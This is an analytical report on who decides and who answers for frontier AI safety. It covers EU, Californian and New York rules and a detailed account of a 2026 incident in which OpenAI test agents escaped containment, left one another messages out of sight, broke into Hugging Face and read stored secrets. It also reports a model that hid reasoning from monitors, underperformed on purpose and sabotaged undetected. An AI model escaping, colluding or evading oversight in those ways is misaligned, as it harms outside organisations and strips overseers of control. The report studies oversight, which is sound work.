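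The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards took a harsher view after the financial crisis, concluding in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three lines model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Defenders can reply that these banks had the model only on paper, and that Arndorfer and Minto wanted to add outside supervisors to it rather than abandon it. Schuett looked for good empirical studies of whether the model works and found very few. The best argument for using it in AI companies is that it makes gaps and conflicts of interest easier to find, which is useful even if its effect on accidents is unknown.

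### Explaining the decision to proceed

Before a company puts a model on the market, it must write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or others influenced the decision. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the information required by Measure 7.2 without delay.

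A company could describe "how" it decided without naming a person, for example by writing that a committee reviewed the evidence and agreed. That would leave out who chaired the committee, who objected and whether anyone could have blocked the release. Measure 10.1 helps a little, because it also requires companies to keep track of their "key decisions" about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. The code requires companies to keep technical documents for ten years, but does not clearly extend this to the record of decisions.

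The public learns less than the AI Office, which receives companies' unredacted frameworks, including a description of who is responsible for what. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. Google's published governance section closely follows the wording of Measure 8.1 and adds no further detail, so Google may have told the AI Office more than it has published.

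Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that regulators cannot see the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. Her criticism is fair for the many smaller choices made before the decision to proceed, which the AI Office may learn about only if an official knows to ask. It is too strong for the decision to proceed itself, which signatories have to describe.

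Incident reports have a similar limitation. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and later supply an analysis of the root cause. Samwald and colleagues specify that this analysis should describe the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including safeguards that failed. The company must also report the chain of events, which could include a manager's decision to let a test continue, but the required items don't include who knew of the danger or who could have stopped it. A company could therefore complete the report without mentioning anything a person did.

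### The code's legal force and who signed it

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They must show compliance either by signing the voluntary code or by other adequate means. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves the legal presumption of compliance for companies that follow harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards.

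The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the safety chapter did not quickly lead companies to publish frameworks that match the standard arrangement. Amazon, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all signed it but were among the eight companies that SaferAI scored 0% for an independent risk officer, the role that the separation rule protects.

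### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

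So far the AI Office has asked providers for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened a tool for whistleblowers.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies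 had changed their practices.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Officials have publicly mentioned security, outside evaluation, monitoring and the incidents themselves, but not Commitment 8. The requests are confidential and may well cover it, but there is no public sign yet that a company has had to defend how it allocates responsibility.

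The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the decisions that mattered most in 2026. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code covers development before release, so if the lawyers are right, signatories have promised more about testing than the Act can require.

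Critics doubt that the Commission has the capacity to check what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes complaints about slow and poorly resourced enforcement. In November, the research group The Future Society and others told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to verify those declarations.

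### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less detail about internal governance. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance practices ensure that it does so.

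The law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes and bars it from making materially misleading statements about doing so. It does not require a named risk owner, an independent risk officer, a board committee or an internal auditor. A company that publishes the name of its decision-maker and then bypasses that person has broken the law, so companies have an incentive to promise only "appropriate governance", which is harder to violate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small by European standards. The EU's ceiling of 3% of yearly sales comes to $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

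SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors therefore get some safety information that does not depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them. The protection against retaliation covers only staff in those safety roles, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

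The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, as would SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version drops this requirement and largely follows SB 53, which refers only generally to governance practices. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

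The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. That law covers many more people than SB 53 does, but it does not require an AI company to set up an anonymous channel or pass reports to its directors.

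## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

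By then, people at OpenAI had let the tests continue after one warning and restarted them after another. The 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is mostly about software, but its dates and a few sentences about staff are enough to identify five points at which someone could have stopped the work or kept it stopped.

### Five chances to stop

| Date | Who knew what | Who could have stopped the work | Whom or what OpenAI leaves unnamed |
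|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Whoever ran the training, and perhaps the team itself | The team, and anyone it told |
| 27 June | On-call staff had traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network | Whoever received the staff's advice, or the staff themselves | The recipient, and whoever let the test continue |
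| 5 July | Responders to an outage had found signs of an intruder; their leaders did not know about the messages | The leaders in charge of the response | The leaders |
| 7 July | Staff knew of the security flaw they had just fixed | Whoever approved the restart | That person, and the evidence they relied on |
| 19 July | Responders had an alert from 12:03 UTC | The responders, who began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC | Whoever gave the order |

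The agents that left each other messages in May were in ordinary training, on tasks that depended on missing files. OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a harsh account of the incident, criticises the company for this because it could not yet explain the behaviour as part of a hacking test. Continuing the training was also more dangerous, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a good score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, disclosed that serious cases of unauthorised messaging had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in.

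It is unclear whether the team that noticed this told anyone. If it did not, OpenAI needed a rule on reporting. If it told a manager who thought the matter minor, OpenAI needed clearer criteria for what counts as serious. If the team could have stopped the training itself and chose not to, a reporting rule would have made no difference.

The on-call staff who handled the alert on 27 June found its cause, which was the difficult part of the job, but advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI does not explain their advice. They may have expected a test of hacking to look like hacking. The agents had taken control of the store of software packages the day before and kept it until the store crashed on 4 July, so stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented most of a week's activity. OpenAI does not disclose whether the on-call staff had noticed the takeover.

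On 5 July, responders investigating the crash found an account that nobody had authorised and signs that somebody had full control of the store. They took the store offline the same day, so the group clearly had the power to intervene. But its leaders lacked information. The message board, OpenAI's term for the place where agents left their notes, was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

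OpenAI's summary contrasts these leaders with the team that had seen the messages in May. It omits the on-call staff, who, according to the technical report, had linked the June alert to the same kind of messages eight days earlier. If the report's wording reflects what the staff understood at the time, and not what investigators worked out later, the information failed to reach the leaders twice. The second failure is harder to excuse because the on-call staff and the leaders were both part of incident response.

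The restart on 7 July was the decision that most needed the missing information. Staff had fixed the flaw they knew about and reported it to the software's supplier. Someone who did not know that agents had spent weeks looking for ways to reach each other and the internet would ask whether that flaw was gone, but might not ask whether the agents were likely to find another. They found one almost at once, and were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board.

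The June test continued without anyone having to act, but someone had to restart the tests in July, on an ordinary Tuesday after the outage had ended. OpenAI writes only that the tests "resumed" and does not say who restarted them.

A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. If the same leaders had repaired the store and restarted the tests a few days later, knowing as little as they did in July, the agents could have reached Hugging Face in the first week of July instead of the second. An early stop would have helped most if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the May team knew.

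Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, and anyone at OpenAI who remembered that might have asked whether its own agents were responsible for the break-in. OpenAI does not disclose whether the team that saw agents on the internet in May knew which sites they had visited.

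Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the runs. During that time, at 14:43 UTC, agents began reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Responders spent at least part of the delay finding the cause, because the alert concerned unusual use of credentials and they linked it to the hacking test only later. OpenAI does not say when they made that link, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay, if any, was spent deciding what to do.

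The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, the last at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. A right to stop tests is of little use at such times unless someone on duty has it or can wake someone who does.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI says the response was slow partly because the incident was hard to classify. It concerned both security staff, who look for intruders, and alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. The company is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment, or unintended model behaviour, to its existing incident plan.

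The protocol has four parts, which match the summer's failures quite closely. First, severity triggers will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a barrier and unauthorised coordination between agents. The May sighting would have met both descriptions. Second, an escalation procedure will cover what employees notice as well as what software detects. Third, OpenAI will specify which teams, including security and safety, must take part in a response, a requirement that might have brought the May team and the July leaders together. The fourth part is the promised clarification of who may pause a run or approve a restart, and it also covers notifying outsiders.

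*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in mid-September that the company was rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. In August, most of the protocol had been promised but not yet put in place, and OpenAI has not published which roles hold which decision rights. It is also unclear whose decision stands if the research team wants to continue and the security team does not.

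The most specific reform is a rule for the first hour after a monitor detects something worrying. OpenAI introduced it in August together with a temporary slowdown in training, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a detection. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who may end the run immediately. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the last step more firmly, as a call to pause at once.

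The new rule moves the burden of proof to people who want the run to continue. They must show that the alert is false, and their uncertainty counts in favour of pausing. In June, the on-call staff in effect needed a strong reason to stop the test, and without one it continued. The change brings a running test closer to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which ignorance leads to inaction.

As an invented example, suppose a pause costs $1 million in idle computers and lost time, and letting a real intrusion continue causes $50 million in damage. If p is the probability that the alert is real, continuing has an expected cost of 50p million dollars, so pausing is cheaper whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. Staff who wait until an intrusion seems more likely than not are using a threshold of 50%, which is 25 times too high in this example.

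The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If $5 million of the damage would fall on the company and the rest on outsiders such as Hugging Face, a company that counts only its own losses will continue until p reaches 20%. A fixed rule can correct for that, because a tired engineer then doesn't have to weigh her employer's losses against those of outsiders.

The main drawback is false alarms. If only one alert in a hundred is real (p = 1%), pausing for every alert does more harm in this example than it prevents. The half-hour check is meant to clear most false alarms before anyone has to pause. If it doesn't, staff may start declaring alerts false out of habit, much as the Therac-25 operator learned to ignore her machine's error messages.

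The on-call staff had confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real and came from a test. Read strictly, the new rule would have required them to pause it, because explaining an alert does not make it false. But the rule could also be read more loosely, so that activity normal for a hacking test counts as a false alarm. If the rule had been in force on 19 July and the page had gone out with the alert, it would have required a pause by about 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

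But both of those alerts came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI attaches the 30-minute rule to its chain-of-thought monitors. It may apply the rule to other serious alerts as well, but it has not clearly committed to doing so. The rule also covers only the pause, so unless the new decision rights set conditions for restarting, someone could follow it and then repeat the mistake of 7 July.

Staff who have the right to stop a run may also be unable to do it quickly. On 23 July, three days after OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, staff reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

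The new arrangements performed poorly in their first public test on 20 September, another Sunday. A research model escaped a restricted training environment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. Someone acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

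That is less than half the delay of 19 July, and detection was much faster. Still, if the 30-minute rule applied, the pause came about two hours late. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic system had already stopped the run. OpenAI had planned automatic shutdown partly for cases where nobody answers a page, but this time somebody answered and the run continued. An automatic backstop can make things worse if the people on duty come to rely on it. OpenAI paused training again, and Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's earlier security upgrades had proved insufficient.

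### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Axios based its account of 27 June on the company's technical report, so the account does not independently confirm what happened that day. Hugging Face published its own findings in July, but its records can't show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

OpenAI has reasons to go easy on itself, but it is unlikely to have invented something as embarrassing as a warning that its own staff dismissed. Omissions are a bigger worry than false statements. OpenAI limited the published report to technical lessons and is reviewing its response process separately, so the report mentions human decisions mostly in passing.

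In July an OpenAI spokesperson had promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.

The outside investigation was more independent but did not cover the decisions. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) openly describes the terms. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the response on 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the restart fell within that period, but the investigation's scope was what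 the agents did and why. It excluded assessing OpenAI's own investigation, its planned reforms and the claims in its technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had included more than 100. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments, worth roughly $400,000.

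METR also discloses that its staff depend on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators admit this, and the same pressure probably affects anyone who needs a company's permission to return.

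*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* presented the investigators' findings on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that this method would fail catastrophically in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice after their first access proved insufficient. The first visit was planned to last only two days. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which is generous access for studying agents, but to study the decisions they would have needed other material, such as the on-call log, messages between staff and interviews with the people who approved the restart.

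METR has called for independent root-cause investigations after incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two areas METR wants them to cover. The first is the scope and character of the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards in place. The work at OpenAI covered much of that for one week in July, but there is still no outside account of the decisions OpenAI's staff made.

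Hindsight makes all five decisions look worse than they may have looked at the time. A reader who knows about the break-in will see the June alert as an obvious warning, but the staff on duty may have dealt with dozens of alerts that led to nothing. OpenAI has not published how many there were, and that number would help more than any other in judging whether the advice was reasonable. The company seems unsure how strongly to criticise its own response. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it changes "could" to "should".

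The stronger word fits the evidence better, because the on-call staff had found the cause and the general danger was already known. In May, METR had published a study of AI agents inside four companies, including OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. By Thompson's standard, executives could not excuse themselves by saying they had not foreseen this particular failure.

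OpenAI's main defence is that its monitors did not cover these tests, and that its current ones would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company tuned those monitors during its investigation to the kinds of behaviour it had found, so the estimate may be too favourable. Critics can also reply that people had been alerted two weeks before the breach, and that others had seen similar behaviour more than six weeks before it. A page would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the test. OODA Loop accuses OpenAI of irresponsible decisions before the break-in and argues that it still "doesn't get it".

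Others have asked mainly for more disclosure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. Forlini noticed that the technical report omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents. Somebody wrote or approved those instructions, so this is another decision for which nobody has been named.

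Publishing the name of the engineer who was on call on 27 June would put the public blame on her for a failure that many people shared, and her colleagues might report less the next time. OpenAI could still have said, without harming anyone, whether the advice went to a research manager, a head of security or no one, and which role approved the restart.

Officials could still ask OpenAI for the records of 27 June and 7 July, which the company did not publish and the outside investigators did not examine. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Axios reports that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. The US Senate is also investigating.

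## OpenAI's decisions to release or hold back models in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed two pauses in training its most advanced models, released the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking, and held back the next version. OpenAI has published a procedure for release decisions, whereas during the Hugging Face incident staff made decisions under time pressure and often at weekends.

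### The path from a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger much worse, and it then needs safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it creates a danger without precedent, and safeguards are then needed even during development. For example, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

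A proposed release goes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study.
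3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff describe the safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.
4. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The term means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates.

The group advises, and Altman or his delegate decides. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so Leadership can go ahead without waiting for its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A recommendation may therefore reflect one person's view, and the framework does not require the group to record dissent. The framework also does not name the members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had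 led the group for two months, but the chair is supposed to rotate.

Advisers can still have a lot of real authority. The group approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm, decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and can request further studies. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy superior mostly approves what a better-informed subordinate recommends. The group probably has the least influence over important launches, because the chief executive will have studied those himself and formed his own view.

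No decision has to go to the board before it takes effect. The board's safety committee can review decisions, demand reports and, according to OpenAI (2025), delay a release. The full board can reverse a decision. In its newer governance document, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but refers readers to the same appendix for details of who decides.

The announcements of 2026 do not name the person who made any of these decisions:

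| Decision | Who spoke for OpenAI | Evidence published | What the announcements leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, disclosed 18 August | Unsigned statement; comments from Altman and two senior colleagues | Descriptions of new barriers and monitors | Exact dates, and who approved the later restart |
| Second training pause, late September | Unsigned statement | An account of the new training environment, in October | Which safeguards would be enough to resume |
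| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The company's president, chief scientist and a research vice-president | Test results, safeguards and known weaknesses | The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 28 September | The head of safety systems | A brief explanation without test results | Who objected, and what the model must do to pass |

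### Two pauses in training

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

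The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for a model at that level. This rule comes closer than any other in the framework to forcing a stop, because it does not depend on anyone's recommendation. But OpenAI stopped only part of the work. It could argue that its new controls satisfied the rule, or that the rule did not yet apply because it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical. Whoever interpreted the rule therefore decided how much of the work had to stop.

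OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but on 18 August it was still only announcing a revision. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

The same day, OpenAI disclosed that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Outsiders learned of the pause only afterwards, so they could not check it at the time. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and Mia Glaese, who leads safety work, said OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

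Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large run. It had said it would first use smaller runs to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which disclosed the restart, says that new safety and security requirements were in place but does not give the results of the smaller runs. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted because the evidence had improved or because it no longer wanted to wait.

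The second pause came within a month. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it began hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education that turned out to be public. The research model had escaped only five days earlier, on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That wording leaves open who has to be confident and what would persuade them.

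OpenAI later gave more detail about the safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline environment for training and testing, and how the company's strongest models attacked it. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Results like these give outsiders a better idea of what OpenAI had to fix than a general promise of stronger security would.

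### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said in the same statement that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

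OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on better safeguards and better behaviour. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

The company also let only a small group of testers use Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first, with a programme for security defenders to follow. This kind of compromise fits the framework, which allows the Safety Advisory Group to propose different conditions for a release instead of opposing it outright.

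Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and this result counted against releasing it. The model had more control over its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer security rules overall.

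That argument is reasonable, but it makes the decision harder to assess. OpenAI was relying more on monitoring than before, even though the model was more dangerous and better at hiding from it. Good test results are somewhat less reassuring when a model can conceal its actions. Someone had to decide that the improvement in behaviour outweighed the loss of oversight. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Glaese on the release, but does not identify who made that judgement.

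### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not yet release GPT-6.1 Astra. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that company researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

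Jain did not explain what the bar was. Failing a test with a pass mark fixed in advance would have left executives little room to argue. If senior staff instead looked at mixed results and decided to wait, they could decide differently about the next model. The framework's thresholds are little help here, because they are based on what a model can do, and Jain was describing what it tends to do.

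The timing of the announcement can be interpreted in different ways. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when most companies would want to show a new model, and a day before AI executives were due at the White House, when evidence of caution was useful.

### What a decision to hold back proves

The GPT-6.1 decision shows that safety objections can prevail at OpenAI, but not that the researchers could have forced the result. Chief executive Sam Altman may have agreed with them or had his own reasons to wait. He had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

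One such case is only weak evidence that OpenAI's safety advisers have a veto, as an invented example shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that they have one and a 50% chance that they can only advise, in which case the chief executive follows their objections 80% of the time. The advisers object to a model, and the company holds it back. This outcome was certain with a veto and 80% likely without one, so the probability of a veto rises only to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. Five such cases in a row would raise it only to about 75%, but a single release over the advisers' objection would prove that they had no veto.

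The most informative cases are those where the chief executive wants to release a model and his advisers do not. OpenAI could publish how often Leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and whether Leadership was more or less cautious than the group. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation on its level of ability, but the framework does not entitle them to the group's advice on whether to release the model, or to an explanation when Leadership rejects that advice.

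A good argument for leaving the final decision to one person is that the chief executive cannot then claim a committee approved a release that causes harm. This works only if the company records that he made the decision or names the person he delegated it to.

### The government's request on GPT-5.6

The US government had more direct influence over an earlier release. In early June, OpenAI agreed to let officials review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The request came out of talks with the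 White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office.

If that account is right, the officials had something close to a veto over each early customer, although they had only made a request. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill has strong reasons not to. The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, has an official role in the procedure but cannot block the outcome. The officials do not appear to have explained publicly how they would choose customers, so their involvement made it no easier for outsiders to find out who had accepted the risk.

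Control over customers also did not extend to internal tests. Three days after Altman spoke to staff, OpenAI's on-call team advised letting the hacking test continue.

### Employees' fears and the new safety requirements

By November, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted that their executives would keep holding models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep those models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

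The sources are anonymous, and Axios does not describe a case in which executives overruled a safety recommendation, so the report is better evidence of distrust than of any particular bad decision. But the sources have direct knowledge of what a release could do, and their distrust matters even if executives made no bad decision, because staff who expect to be ignored have less reason to raise concerns.

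An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Axios does not specify them. They may be the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the day the company announced the GPT-6.1 delay. OpenAI argues there that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The spokesperson may instead have been referring to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November statement about safeguards from training to release.

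The September guidelines would change who can stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. A person from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

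Several other rules support the veto. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The senior person in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

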